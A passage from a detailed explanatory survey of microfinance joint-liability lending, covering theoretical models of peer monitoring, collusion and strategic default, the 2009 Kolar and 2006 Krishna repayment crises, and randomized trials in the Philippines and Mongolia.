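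Field reports collected by Ghatak and Guinnane suggest that small groups work better. A study of a Nepalese programme found less mutual trust in groups of more than 20, and a Ghanaian scheme with groups of up to 100 had serious trouble supervising and collecting its loans. But members of small groups do not always watch one another. At BancoSol, a Bolivian lender with groups of five to seven, a third of the groups in one survey met only by chance. In a Burkina Faso programme, some groups, apparently formed by its officials, included people who had never met.

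Studies by Wenner and Wydick found better repayment in groups whose members had closer ties and knew more about one another, but Ghatak and Guinnane consider the evidence inconclusive, partly because borrowers choose whether to join. Giné and Karlan later measured how closely members of Philippine centres monitored one another with and without joint liability.

### Lending in turn

Conning advises lenders to stagger loans, because monitoring works better when the members of a group do not all have loans at once. In the running example, suppose one partner borrows first and the other can borrow only if the first repays. The second woman's loan is worth 65 to her. If the first woman gambles, the chance of that loan falls from 90 per cent to 50, so the second woman loses 26 on average. That gives her more reason to watch than the liability payment of 50 did, and she owes nothing if her partner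 fails. The economist Prabal Roy Chowdhury similarly argued in 2005 that members who all borrow at once may watch one another too little and that lending in sequence can correct this.

Under this method, the second woman has to wait for her loan. Nobody is waiting after the last borrower, so the lender has to offer another round of loans to give the others a reason to watch her.

Varian found that lending to members one after another also makes groups harder to bribe. In his model, a bank interviews one member of a group and lends to all of them or to none. Four good borrowers are deciding whether to admit a fifth, whose project will return nothing. She offers to divide her whole loan among them if they let her in. If everyone borrows at once, the four will refuse her only if their own projects at least double the money. If they borrow in a random order and her failure stops later loans,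 they will refuse whenever their projects return more than about 1.33 per 1 lent.

### When partners bargain against the lender

Stiglitz's contract works because partners can make private agreements with each other. Laffont and Rey asked what happens when partners use such agreements against the lender, and whether the lender would be better off if partners could not make them.

Suppose a borrower runs a trade that returns 200 if it succeeds. Working hard raises her chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent but takes effort that she values at 30. The lender needs to get back 115 on average, so it will lend only if she works hard, since otherwise the trade returns only 100 on average. She will work hard only if she keeps at least 75 when she succeeds, because 0.4 × 75 = 30. The lender can then take at most 125 from each success, or 112.50 on average, so it refuses the loan, even though hard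 work would leave 35 to share between them after covering her effort and the lender's 115.

| What the partners can do | Least each must keep on average | Most the lender can collect on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see each other's work | 67.50 | 112.50 |
| See it and make private bargains | 43.40 | 136.60 |
| See it but make no private bargains | 30.00 | 150.00 |

As with unseen switching, partners who cannot see each other's work gain nothing from a group contract, because each must still expect at least 75 from her own success, no matter how much of that amount depends on her partner.

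If partners see each other's work and make no private bargains, the lender doesn't need joint liability, because it can ask them who worked hard. Before the results are known, it asks each woman whether her partner did. If she says no, she receives 7 at once but must pay 10 if her partner then succeeds. On average, she loses 2 by accusing her partner falsely and gains 2 by accusing her truthfully, so she tells the truth. The lender can then give each woman 30 when her partner vouches for her, which is just enough to compensate her for her effort.

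Partners who can bargain would defeat this scheme by agreeing to stay idle, vouch for each other and collect 30 each. Laffont and Rey prove that the lender then does best to stop asking the partners about each other. It should let each woman keep about 53.60 if both projects succeed and nothing otherwise. Partners who decide together choose between both working hard and both idling, and idling cuts the chance that both projects succeed from 81 per cent to 25. A reward that depends on both projects therefore motivates the pair more cheaply than two separate rewards, so the lender can afford the loan that it would have refused to either woman alone.

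Laffont and Rey conclude that banks benefit from what partners know about each other, even if the partners collude, but not from the collusion itself. Stiglitz's result, by contrast, depends on partners acting together. The results differ because of whether the lender can use partners' reports on each other. Under a plain group loan with no reports, partners who see each other's work but cannot make agreements behave as if they saw nothing, so the lender needs them to bargain. A lender that can collect honest reports would prefer that they not bargain.

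Poor borrowers can still make such bargains. A village elder could collect both women's earnings and share them out as agreed. Laffont and Rey show that he need not see the work himself, because he can use the same method of paid accusations to learn who worked.

In this model, an occasional glimpse of a partner's work is as good as full knowledge if it distinguishes hard work from idleness at least as well as the project's success or failure does. Here, a good impression must be at least 1.8 times as likely when the woman is working hard as when she is idle. Vaguer impressions shrink the advantage of the group loan, and impressions that carry no information eliminate it. The lender also does no better with a group than with individual loans if watching costs each woman more than 16.70, or five-ninths of the cost of hard work.

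Private bargains between borrowers can also distort the choice of partners. In Ghatak's model, a risky borrower could not afford to bribe a safe one. *Group Lending with Adverse Selection* (Laffont and N'Guessan, 1999) describes a contract under which a safe borrower can instead gain enough to pay a risky one. The bank offers pairs of risky borrowers easy terms when one partner fails, because such pairs would otherwise refuse the loan. A safe borrower can then profit by joining a risky one and posing as risky, since she benefits from the easy terms whenever her partner fails. The best contract that withstands this still does better than individual loans, but it leaves mixed pairs with a surplus at the bank's expense, and some worthwhile projects go without credit.

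## Why would borrowers make one another repay, and when does a whole group default together?

The discussion so far has assumed that every borrower whose project succeeds pays what she owes. In *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral*, Besley and Coate (1995) studied borrowers who are liable for one another's loans and can default strategically, choosing not to repay even when they are able to. They found that joint liability can raise or lower repayment.

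### When a borrower prefers to pay

Ghatak and Guinnane give a simple version of the argument. The lender's only punishment is never to lend to a defaulter again. A borrower with output Y who owes *r* repays if

u(Y) − u(Y − r) ≤ B,

where u measures how well off she is with a given amount of money and B is what future loans are worth to her. The left side is the hardship of paying. It shrinks as she earns more, so there is some output, *x*, above which she repays.

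Under joint liability, both partners lose their credit unless the bank receives both repayments. A woman whose partner doesn't repay must therefore pay 2r to keep her own credit. This hurts more than paying r, so she does it only if her output is above some higher level, *y*.

The running example has no middling harvests, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose instead that a borrower's output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of her partner's, and that each woman owes 0.09. If she would give up at most 45 per cent of her output to keep access to future loans, she repays her own loan when her output is above 0.2 (*x*) and both loans when it is above 0.4 (*y*). The gap between *x* and *y* is wider if the hardship of repaying fades more slowly as income rises. For example, if her hardship depends on the fall in the square root of her output rather than on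 the share she gives up, and the debt and *x* stay the same, *y* rises to 0.7.

### Where joint liability gains and where it loses

Two partners can end the season in one of four positions.

| Partners' outputs | Chance if y = 0.4 | Chance if y = 0.7 | Loans repaid, individual liability | Loans repaid, joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both above x | 64% | 64% | 2 | 2 |
| One below x, the other above y | 24% | 12% | 1 | 2 |
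| One below x, the other between x and y | 8% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Both below x | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0 |

Joint liability gains a repayment in the second row, because one member carries the other. It loses one in the third row. The woman with a middling harvest would have paid her own debt, but she can't save her credit without paying twice, so she pays nothing. Adding up the rows gives a repayment rate of

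(1 − x)² + 2x(1 − y).

When x is 0.2, the repayment rate under joint liability is 88 per cent if y is 0.4 and 76 per cent if y is 0.7. Under individual liability, it is 80 per cent in both cases. Joint liability gives a higher repayment rate only if y is below (1 + x)/2, which is 0.6 here.

These figures assume that two women who could each pay their own loan always do so. But if both have outputs between x and y, each will pay only if she expects the other to pay, so two women who distrust each other will both default. Such pairs make up 4 per cent of the total when y is 0.4 and 25 per cent when y is 0.7. If all of them defaulted, the repayment rates would drop to 84 and 51 per cent. When one partner's output is above y, the bank is still repaid because she will pay for both if she must, though her partner may take advantage of this and leave her to repay both loans.

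A lender can reduce the loss by making members liable for only part of one another's debts. *Optimal (Partial) Group Liability in Microfinance Lending* (2012) presents a model in which greater liability makes members help one another more, up to the point where it drives them to default on purpose. The best level is therefore between no liability and full liability. In the example with y at 0.7, a woman liable for only 40 per cent of her partner's debt would pay that share whenever her output was above about 0.36. The lender would then recover 82 per cent of what it was owed, compared with 76 per cent under full liability and 80 per cent under none.

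### What social collateral adds

The bank makes the same threat to every borrower, but a partner who could lose her own credit can add other penalties, such as refusing to help at harvest. Ghatak and Guinnane apply these penalties to a woman who can repay but refuses, while her partner is willing to pay her own share.

Suppose fear of them leads such a woman to pay whenever her output is above 0.12, instead of 0.2. A middling partner then defaults only if the other woman's output is below 0.12.

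| | y = 0.4 | y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 80% | 80% |
| Joint liability, no social collateral | 88% | 76% |
| Joint liability with social collateral | 91% | 84% |

When y is 0.7, the chance of being in the losing row falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent, and joint liability beats individual liability unless y exceeds 0.87. Social collateral cannot close the gap completely, because a woman with an output of 0.05 cannot pay 0.09 however angry her partner is, and the partner must still decide whether to pay for both.

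Some evidence suggests that the penalties are real. Karlan's *Social connections and group banking* used records from FINCA-Peru, a lender that formed groups in a way close to random assignment. Members who lived closer to the rest of their group, or shared their culture, repaid and saved more. Relationships soured after a default, and members seemed to know which defaulters deserved this. Peer selection is an unlikely explanation because borrowers had not picked their friends as partners, and a later referral experiment more directly separated the effects of peer selection and peer pressure. Close neighbours may also help each other more, which would raise repayment without any threat.

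How much pressure partners will apply is less clear. Ghatak and Guinnane cite a 1998 model by Diagne in which neither partner knows how willing the other is to punish or to endure punishment. In that model, peer pressure works only because a would-be defaulter cannot bear passive sanctions, presumably things like a neighbour's coldness.

A high repayment rate also does not show that borrowers are better off. In *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market*, Arnold, Reeder and Steger examined which contract would survive if lenders competed for borrowers in Besley and Coate's model. Individual loans may win even where group loans have the higher repayment rate and could carry the lower interest rate, because group lending can cause large deadweight losses, which hurt one person without benefiting anyone else, as when a woman loses her credit because her partner defaulted.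 An earlier working paper on the same model, *Microfinance and markets* (2009), finds that competition may also leave some borrowers, or whole categories of borrowers, without loans, and that social sanctions reduce these problems but do not remove them.

### Asking partners about each other

Much of the waste comes from punishing borrowers who had nothing to pay with, because the bank cannot tell them from borrowers who are hiding money. In *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, Rai and Sjostrom (2004) proposed that the bank ask the borrowers' partners, who know which is which. They concluded that lending is efficient only if borrowers report on each other, and that neither individual liability nor joint liability on its own is efficient.

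In a simple example, two women each owe 80 and run the safe project, which returns 200 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. The bank can refuse a defaulter credit for as long as it likes, so it can set her loss from default anywhere up to 200.

- Under individual liability, a successful woman pays 80 only if default would cost her at least 80. One woman in ten fails honestly and bears that cost, which averages 8 per borrower.
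- Under joint liability, a successful woman must be willing to pay 160 when her partner fails, so default must cost her 160. It now falls only on pairs in which both fail, one in a hundred, and averages 1.60.
- With reports, the bank imposes a cost of 80 on each partner if it receives less than 160, and raises this to 160 for a woman whose partner testifies that she has money. A successful woman then pays both debts. Pairs who both fail bear only the smaller penalty, which averages 0.80.

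The accuser's own penalty is the same whatever she says, so she has no reason to lie.

The partners would gain nothing from a private bargain to defeat this scheme. A successful woman might offer to buy her unlucky partner's silence. If the partner keeps quiet and the bank gets nothing, each woman bears a cost of 80. The successful woman is 80 better off than if she had paid 160, but she would have to give all of that to her partner, who would otherwise have lost nothing. Two successful women who both plead poverty would each save 80 and lose 80. In their earlier working paper, Rai and Sjostrom likewise claim that their mechanism is efficient whether or not villagers can enforce agreements among themselves.

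In Laffont and Rey, the lender had to stop asking for reports once partners could collude, because it paid women for favourable ones. The bank in this example does not pay for favourable reports, so the two results do not conflict.

Private bargains also undermine the case for having borrowers report on one another, by making the reports unnecessary. If two women, before either knew how her season would go, could sign a binding promise that the lucky one would cover the unlucky one, they would insure each other under any loan contract. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (2002), a summary of the working paper, therefore makes any justification for joint liability depend on limits to what borrowers can agree among themselves.

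Between these extremes, partners can strike a deal only after they know their results, and reports then change who bears the loss. Suppose plain joint liability carries a penalty of 80. A successful woman will not pay 160 to avoid it, but she will if her unsuccessful partner promises 80 worth of work in return. The bank recovers everything, and the unsuccessful woman repays her own debt in labour even though her season failed. If she could report her partner, she would not have to make that promise. This is presumably what Rai and Sjostrom mean when they write that reports increase the bargaining power of unsuccessful borrowers.

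Some lenders informally collect members' reports on one another. At group meetings, staff can learn from the other members who is withholding repayment and press that person in front of the group.

### How one default becomes five

In a larger group, a woman who stops repaying, like the one in the third row of the earlier table, can cause others to default. Suppose five women each owe 0.09 and will pay at most 45 per cent of their output to keep their credit. Their outputs are 0.10, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.90. The first defaults. The other four would each have repaid an individual loan, but now each also owes a quarter of the first woman's debt, which brings the total to more than the second woman will pay. The remaining three then owe 0.15 each, which the third will not pay. The fourth defaults when her share reaches 0.225. The last woman, now liable for all five debts, also defaults, and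 the bank gets nothing.

The same five women together earned 1.97 and owed 0.45, or 23 per cent of their earnings. If they had pooled their incomes and decided as one household, they would have repaid everything. Ghatak and Guinnane note more generally that partners who fully share income cover each other's debts whatever the contract says, so a formal guarantee changes nothing for them.

In a large group without pooling, collapse can be sudden. Suppose a share *m* of the members refuse to pay for reasons of their own, and let *p* be the share of all members who end up paying. Each payer owes 1/p loans, so she needs an output above 0.2/p, and

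p = (1 − m)(1 − 0.2/p).

If no borrower refuses outright to repay, at most 72 per cent repay, which is fewer than under individual liability. That maximum falls to 60 per cent if one in ten refuses and to 40 per cent if one in five does. If more than one in five refuse, the equation has no solution and everyone stops paying.

Jasso-Fuentes, Quintos and Yang (2025), in *Group Survival Probability under Contagion in Microlending*, model contagion without explaining why it happens. They assume that each ordinary member may fail on her own, and that each such failure has a fixed chance *q* of causing each of the other members to fail. The group defaults if its leader fails or if all the ordinary members do. Without contagion, adding members always makes it less likely that all of them fail. They prove that with any contagion, the probability that a group of similar members defaults approaches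 1 as the group grows.

If each member has a 50 per cent chance of failing on her own, and each such failure has a one in four chance (*q*) of bringing down any given survivor, the chance that all the ordinary members fail is 50 per cent for one, 27 per cent for six and 53 per cent for twenty. The best group size is therefore finite, and usually small when contagion is strong. The model leaves out two things that matter in the five-woman example. It assumes that a member brought down by contagion cannot bring down anyone else, because such chains made the mathematics intractable, and that the danger to each survivor does not grow with the debts she has to cover. The result is also not based on repayment data.

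### A religious ruling in Kolar

Whole groups can also default because the same misfortune hits everybody. In November 2016 the Indian government invalidated 86 per cent of the country's cash overnight. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Leveraging social capital in low-income communities has benefits but also hidden dangers*, which covers about two million microfinance borrowers, default rates jumped from 2 per cent to over 40 per cent. Researchers cannot easily tell from such an episode whether members defaulted because of one another. For that, they need an event that stops some members from paying without affecting their partners' finances.

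Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce (2011), in *Strategic Default in joint liability groups*, studied a wave of defaults in the southern Indian state of Karnataka. Lenders there had expanded fast, often to women who already owed money elsewhere, and some clients spent an hour or two a day going from one repayment meeting to the next. Then the silk-reeling trade declined. On 28 January 2009, after a man whose wife was deep in debt attempted suicide, the Anjuman Committee of Kolar, a local Muslim body, forbade Muslims to repay microfinance loans, saying that charging interest was sinful. Muslim borrowers stopped paying at once. The ban did not apply to Hindu borrowers, but many belonged to lending centres with Muslim members, and a default by any member made the others ineligible for new loans.

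The three economists matched the records of seven lenders, covering 54,435 loans. Many women had loans in several centres with different shares of Muslims, so the economists could compare how the same woman repaid in each. This comparison is useful because Hindus who join mostly Muslim centres may differ from those who do not. After the ruling, each extra percentage point of Muslims in a centre raised the chance that a Hindu member's loan was in default at maturity by about half a percentage point. Among Hindus with several loans in mixed centres, the increase was 0.4 points.

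They also looked for a critical mass of Muslims in the group. Default by Hindus rose 18 percentage points more in groups that were 6 to 25 per cent Muslim than in groups with the fewest Muslims, though this estimate is imprecise. It rose 29 points more in groups that were over 25 per cent Muslim. In a survey of the area, 89 per cent of Hindus who had missed payments said they had the money and chose not to pay.

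This is good evidence that defaults spread within centres, and it fits the case in Besley and Coate's model where group lending does worse than individual lending. It does not fit a sudden collapse, because default rose with the share of Muslims and Giné and colleagues found many groups in which only some members defaulted. Lenders may not have fully enforced the group penalty, or some women may have hoped to be treated as individuals.

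The guarantee may not be the only reason default spread. Default by Hindus rose by about 14 percentage points even in the groups with the fewest Muslims, so something else also contributed, perhaps doubt about whether the lenders would stay. New lending in Kolar fell steeply after the ruling, and a woman who expects no further loans has little reason to repay her current one. Giné and colleagues argue that if the ruling had merely made default respectable, women would have defaulted equally in all their centres. But the shame of defaulting may differ between centres, since it is easier to stay away from a meeting when half the members already have. Their paper was also a preliminary draft.

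The lenders' own rules made matters worse by forbidding late payments and giving staff no authority to reschedule loans. Members who wanted to pay were listed as defaulters along with the rest of their group, and they had no way to persuade staff to consider their cases separately. The reports that Rai and Sjostrom recommend would have given them a way to do so.

### The Krishna crisis

Three years earlier, in the Krishna district of Andhra Pradesh, the lender Spandana had responded differently to a similar collapse. On 9 March 2006 the district's chief administrator closed more than 50 branches of Spandana and another large lender, accused them of high interest rates and unethical collection, and told borrowers to stop paying. Within two days everyone had stopped. Spandana publicly gave up joint liability on existing loans and offered new credit to any woman who repaid, however late she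 was and whatever her partners did.

Breza, in *Peer Effects and Loan Repayment*, used this crisis to ask whether borrowers still influenced one another once the guarantee had gone. She relied on where each woman stood in her 50-week loan when the crisis struck, because neighbours might behave alike only because the same flood or angry village leader affected them all. A woman in week 48 had two instalments left and a new loan within reach, while a woman in week 2 owed nearly everything. More than 60 per cent of those near the end eventually repaid, against fewer than 20 per cent of those at the beginning. Groups within the same centre had often started their loans at different times, so Breza could compare women whose peers happened to be near the end of their loans with women whose peers happened to be near the start.

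If all the other women in her centre repaid, a borrower was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to repay. A simple comparison without this method put the figure at 64 points, because much of the likeness between neighbours comes from shared circumstances. The influence mostly helped the lender. Peers who repaid led women with weak incentives to repay too, and Breza estimates that this raised the lender's revenue by 10 per cent. Using other Indian data, Li, Liu and Deininger (2009) estimated an influence of similar size in *How Important are Peer Effects in Group Lending?*, with a member 15 per cent more likely to repay in full if all the others did.

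In Breza's data, repayment rates in villages clustered around 50 to 60 per cent by November 2009, but many centres, with about 20 women each, had repaid completely or not at all. One would expect this pattern from joint liability, but the lender had already dropped that rule. All-or-nothing repayment is therefore weak evidence that a guarantee caused it, because women who meet every week and see who has paid can repay or default together without one.

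The two episodes differ in many ways besides the guarantee, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. In Kolar, a woman who was willing to repay gained nothing by doing so when her partners refused. In Krishna, she could still earn a new loan by repaying on her own, and borrowers eventually repaid about 45 per cent of the money outstanding when the crisis began.

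## What happened when lenders dropped joint liability in randomized trials?

In two trials run with Giné and Karlan, Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines dropped joint liability, chose at random which borrowers the change affected, and kept everything else about its loans the same. Unlike the mass defaults in Kolar and Krishna, such trials can show how much the guarantee matters in ordinary years.

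### Removing the guarantee from existing centres

The first trial covered all 169 of the bank's centres on the island of Leyte. In August 2004 the bank removed joint liability from 11 of them, chosen at random, one for each loan officer. It waited to see whether default would rise sharply, then converted 24 more in November and another 45 the following May. The other 89 kept joint liability. Giné and Karlan followed the bank's records until May 2007, long enough for a woman who borrowed without a break to finish nine loans.

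In the converted centres, women no longer had to co-sign or pay one another's loans. They still paid in front of everyone at the weekly meeting, but the meetings no longer covered who was behind. The interest rate, the length of the loans and the promise of larger ones stayed the same. The bank moved the common group and centre funds into members' own savings accounts, though each woman still had to save the same total amount. Nobody told the women they were in an experiment. Centres could object and keep the old terms, but none did, and the researchers often saw groups clap at the news.

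Comparing women who signed up for joint liability with women who signed up for individual liability mixes the effect of peer selection with the effects of monitoring and enforcement, because the contracts may attract different people. On Leyte, the 3,285 women who were borrowing in August 2004 had all joined under joint liability, so any effect of peer selection had already occurred. Removing the guarantee left the same women in the same groups and took away only a reason to monitor one another and press for repayment. Any resulting rise in default would measure how much peer monitoring and enforcement had contributed to repayment.

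Even this comparison becomes less reliable over time, because women leave or take out loans of different sizes under the new rules. Giné and Karlan therefore looked separately at loans that women had taken before their centre converted and finished repaying afterwards, since the conversion could not have affected who took those loans or how large they were.

### Repayment after the change

Giné and Karlan compared the change in each measure at converted centres with the change over the same months at centres that kept joint liability. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average across all the loans, and the second is the effect of removing joint liability, in percentage points. The standard error, in parentheses, indicates how far chance could have moved the estimate. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

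| | Existing borrowers, all loans | Existing borrowers, loans running at conversion | Women who joined later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly instalments not paid in full | 7.5%; +0.5 (1.4) | 7.3%; +0.3 (1.5) | 6.9%; +0.5 (0.6) |
| Loans with money owing on the due date | 4.5%; +0.8 (1.2) | 1.0%; +0.6 (0.9) | 16.8%; +1.3 (1.9) |
| Loans with money owing 30 days later | 3.1%; +1.1 (1.1) | 0.0%; 0.0 (0.0) | 12.9%; +2.5 (1.8) |
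| Share of the balance owing 30 days later | 0.1%; 0.0 (0.1) | 0.0%; 0.0 (0.0) | 0.3%; 0.0 (0.1) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. Late payment was common, with 43 per cent of existing borrowers' loans having at least one week without a full instalment, but removing the guarantee had no measurable effect on it either (a fall of 0.4 points, with a standard error of 3.4).

The estimates for loans with money still owing after 30 days lean towards more default, by 1.1 percentage points among existing borrowers and 2.5 among later ones. The text of Giné and Karlan's 2014 article gives the first figure a minus sign, which does not match their table. The sums owed were small. About 13 per cent of the later joiners' loans had something owing after 30 days, but the unpaid part averaged roughly 2 per cent of the loan.

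The estimates may reflect more pressure from loan officers as well as less pressure from partners. Among women who had recently left, those from converted centres were less likely to have been forced out by other members and more likely to have been forced out by the officer. However, officers don't seem to have spent more time on converted centres. In diaries they kept for a week in January 2006, they recorded an average of 156 minutes per centre collecting repayments, with no significant difference between converted and unconverted centres.

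### Larger centres and smaller loans

Centres grew when lenders dropped the guarantee. Conversion added 2.8 active borrowers (standard error 1.4) to an average of about 15 per centre. Most of the growth came from new members. Centres gained an average of 2.5 new members every three months, and converted centres gained 0.84 more (standard error 0.26). By May 2007, about 32 per cent of the converted centres had closed, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Giné and Karlan estimate the difference at 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 8, so it could be due to chance.

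Loans shrank at the same time. Existing borrowers took 925 pesos less per loan (317) than the average of 6,844, and later joiners took 818 less (195). The additional borrowers roughly offset the smaller loans, so the total lent per centre did not change measurably. Poorer newcomers cannot fully explain the smaller loans, because established borrowers also took less. The loan officers denied restricting anyone. They said that women's own accounts filled faster once the common funds were gone, and that women withdrew the money at the end of a loan, which lowered what they could borrow next. If so, the change may have helped the women at the bank's expense.

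In the 2009 version of their paper, Giné and Karlan also report that conversion made established members slightly more likely to stop borrowing and newer members less likely to do so. Some established members apparently preferred having the guarantee. Where competing lenders offered only joint-liability loans, existing Green Bank borrowers became 6 points (3) more likely to also hold one of those loans.

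The new members seem, if anything, to have been safer borrowers. In a November 2005 survey, Giné and Karlan asked women how often they had struggled to make their payments over the previous three months, whether or not they eventually paid. This could not be learned from the bank's records, because under joint liability partners may cover a woman's shortfall. New members of converted centres reported less difficulty than new members of unconverted ones, though the evidence is statistically weak. Established members reported the same level of difficulty in both. Giné and Karlan conclude that safer borrowers had been avoiding joint liability.

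This result does not necessarily contradict Ghatak's prediction that joint liability brings safe borrowers back. In his model the lender cuts the repayment when it adds the liability payment, but Green Bank charged the same interest with or without the guarantee. In the running example, a safe woman with a safe partner would pay an extra 4.50 on average for the guarantee with no reduction in her own repayment, so she might well prefer to do without it. The Leyte trial did not test whether a cheaper joint-liability loan would have attracted safe borrowers like her.

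### How closely members watched one another

The main direct evidence on peer monitoring comes from the same survey, in which Giné and Karlan asked members about one another and checked some of the answers against the bank's records.

Women's estimates of how many payments another member had missed over three months were off by about two-thirds of a payment on average. In converted centres, the error was larger by 0.09 (0.05) for established members and by 0.26 (0.10) for newer members. Newer members were also 6 percentage points (3) worse at predicting who would miss a payment in the next three months, which they got right 78 per cent of the time on average. Established members were only 2 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversion made no difference to how well either group answered the simpler question of whether someone had missed any payment at all.

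Members of converted centres therefore seem to have known a little less about one another, and the effect was clearer among women who had never been liable for other members. Giné and Karlan point out that this knowledge need not come from watching, since a woman who has to contribute to a neighbour's missed instalment will remember it. They also note that their measure is closer to checking one another's accounts than to monitoring in the usual sense, knowing what a partner does with her loan.

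In the survey, removing the guarantee did not significantly change that kind of monitoring, which Stiglitz's theory requires, among either established or newer members. Established members of these centres knew what business another member ran only about 48 per cent of the time, and newer members 41 per cent, whereas Stiglitz assumed that neighbours see one another's projects without effort.

Dropping joint liability also changed who joined. Under individual liability, established members were more likely to know a newcomer well, but newcomers were less likely to know one another. Giné and Karlan think that women had avoided bringing in close friends and relatives whom they might later have to punish. Without that risk, individual members invited the people closest to them, and the centre made fewer joint decisions about whom to admit. This runs against the common view that joint liability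 makes women choose partners they know well.

### Women with few ties

Dropping joint liability had no effect on default on average, but Giné and Karlan found that the effect differed between women with many ties to their centre and women with few. In November 2004, before the second and third rounds of conversion, a surveyor asked each woman at a meeting to stand. The others raised a hand if they were related to her, had been her friend since childhood, had bought something from her or visited her every week. The average woman had at least one such tie to about 41 per cent of the others.

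For a woman with no ties to others in her centre, the share of her loan that was overdue on the due date rose by about 0.9 percentage points when joint liability was removed. (The published table gives no unit, but the estimates make sense only as percentage points.) The increase was smaller for better-connected women and disappeared for a woman with ties to about 72 per cent of her centre.

Giné and Karlan suggest that well-connected women kept paying after joint liability ended because meetings were still public and they had a reputation to protect. Women with few ties had less to fear from public shame, so the joint guarantee may have been what kept them paying. If joint liability had worked by letting members threaten one another's friendships, its removal should instead have weakened repayment most among well-connected women, who had the most to lose.

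The evidence on social ties is suggestive but not strong. Giné and Karlan tried ten measures of these ties, and three gave a statistically significant result. One was whether other members bought from the borrower, and the other two were indices that include that question. Measures of trust, such as whether anyone had lent her money, gave no clear result. The tie that mattered may have been commercial, since a woman whose customers attend the weekly meeting could lose sales if they see her default.

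### Starting from scratch in new villages

A lender cannot repeatedly surprise its borrowers, so the Leyte result is most useful to a bank considering converting its existing joint-liability groups. For the second trial, Giné and Karlan used Green Bank's expansion into new areas, where women would know the terms before they joined. Between August 2005 and August 2007, the bank's staff identified 124 suitable villages. The researchers randomly assigned 43 to joint liability, 41 to individual liability and 40 to a phased contract, under which members were liable for one another only during the first loan. Groups under all three contracts held weekly meetings. This trial measures the combined effect of peer selection, monitoring and enforcement and cannot separate them.

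| | Average | Individual liability | Joint liability for the first loan only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly instalments not paid in full | 9.8% | −0.4 (1.6) | −0.1 (1.6) |
| Loans with money owing on the due date | 12.2% | −1.8 (2.6) | −1.0 (2.6) |
| Loans with money owing 30 days later | 6.8% | −1.8 (1.4) | −1.5 (1.3) |
| Share of the balance owing 30 days later | 1.4% | −0.2 (0.4) | −0.4 (0.4) |

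The second and third columns give the difference from joint liability in percentage points. Default was no higher without the guarantee, and was slightly lower in all the estimates. Average loan size did not differ significantly.

The comparison is less clean than in the first trial because the bank did not open a centre in every village. It opened one in 27 of the 43 joint-liability villages, 23 of the 41 individual-liability villages and 18 of the 40 phased ones. Some villages were left out because the women were not interested, but Giné and Karlan report that officers were unwilling to lend without guarantors in certain places. If officers avoided the riskiest villages only when loans had no guarantors, the remaining individual-liability villages would be safer than average, and their repayment would make individual liability look better than it is. In the individual-liability villages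 that the bank entered, 46 per cent of business owners had wanted a loan beforehand, compared with 39 per cent in the joint-liability villages, which suggests that the remaining villages differed.

But the officers' explanation does not quite fit the numbers. They were most reluctant to enter the phased villages, where the women would have guaranteed one another's first loans. The shortfall there was 17 points (9). In individual-liability villages it was 5 points (10), which could easily be chance.

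According to diaries from 44 of the new centres in July 2008, officers also spent 90 minutes a week more (36) on repayment in an individual-liability centre than in a joint-liability one. The average for all centres was 108 minutes. An officer looks after 10 to 15 centres, so the extra work would come to between 15 and 22 hours a week. In the 2009 version, Giné and Karlan say that this may be why default did not rise. If so, the bank replaced unpaid peers with a paid monitor, which is the choice that Conning analysed. Although the paper is best known for finding no difference, Giné and Karlan judge that joint liability was probably the more profitable contract in the new areas.

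### How much default was there to prevent?

At the start of the first trial, fewer than one borrower in a thousand still owed money 30 days after the due date. Over the whole trial, the share of existing borrowers' balances still unpaid after 30 days averaged 0.1 per cent, or about 7 pesos (13 US cents) on the average loan. No contract could have improved repayment by much, so the trial could show only whether dropping joint liability made it worse.

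A large increase in default would have shown up, but a moderate one might not have. By a common rule of thumb, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. For existing borrowers on Leyte, the standard error on the share of loans with money owing after 30 days was 1.1 points, so default would have had to double, from about 3 per cent to 6, for the trial to detect the increase reliably. In the new villages the figure is 3.9 points, on an average of 6.8 per cent.

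When default is rare, a trial must be very large to detect a difference in default rates. If 1% of loans defaulted under individual liability and joint liability halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 loans under each contract to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming loan outcomes are independent. If 10% defaulted under individual liability, it would need about 430 under each contract.

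Loans in the same centre are not independent, because the women share a loan officer, a market and the weather, and they may stop paying at the same time. With 20 loans to a centre and an outcome correlation of only 0.1, the trial needs nearly three times as many loans as it would if they were independent. That is about 680 centres under each contract, while the Leyte trial had 169 in all.

Green Bank had good reason to think it could drop the guarantee on Leyte without losing money, since Giné and Karlan could rule out an increase of more than about 0.1 percentage points in the share of balances overdue on the due date. But the result is much weaker evidence that peer monitoring and peer enforcement do nothing. Giné and Karlan suggest that these may matter only in extreme circumstances, which were too rare over the three years to affect the averages. The averages would therefore not have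 shown the effect of a guarantee that helped only in a crisis like the one in Krishna, or did harm only in one like Kolar's.

Green Bank also enforced joint liability loosely. In the 2009 version, Giné and Karlan note that the bank was already giving new loans to women in good standing while their partners were in default. Even in centres that kept the guarantee, women therefore faced little threat of losing credit over a partner's default, so dropping it mainly removed their duty to contribute to a partner's arrears. Dropping a strictly enforced rule might have had larger effects, for better or worse. But Giné and Karlan know of no microlender that applies the rule strictly, so the trials may be a fair test of joint liability as lenders practise it.

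### The Mongolian trial

XacBank, one of Mongolia's main banks, ran a trial in 2008 and 2009 that measured the loans' effects on borrowers as well as repayment (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011, *Group lending or individual lending?*). The setting was quite unlike Leyte. Mongolia is the least densely populated country in the world, and the 40 villages in the trial were on average 170 kilometres from a paved road. Lenders there had traditionally offered individual loans, partly because they doubted that a nomadic people had strong enough ties outside the family for group loans to work.

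About 30 poorer women signed up in each village before the researchers randomly assigned 15 villages to joint-liability loans, 15 to individual loans and 10 to no loans during the trial. In the joint-liability villages, the women formed their own groups of about 7 to 15 and had to save a fifth of the loan together before applying. If a group did not repay in full, the bank would stop lending to all of its members.

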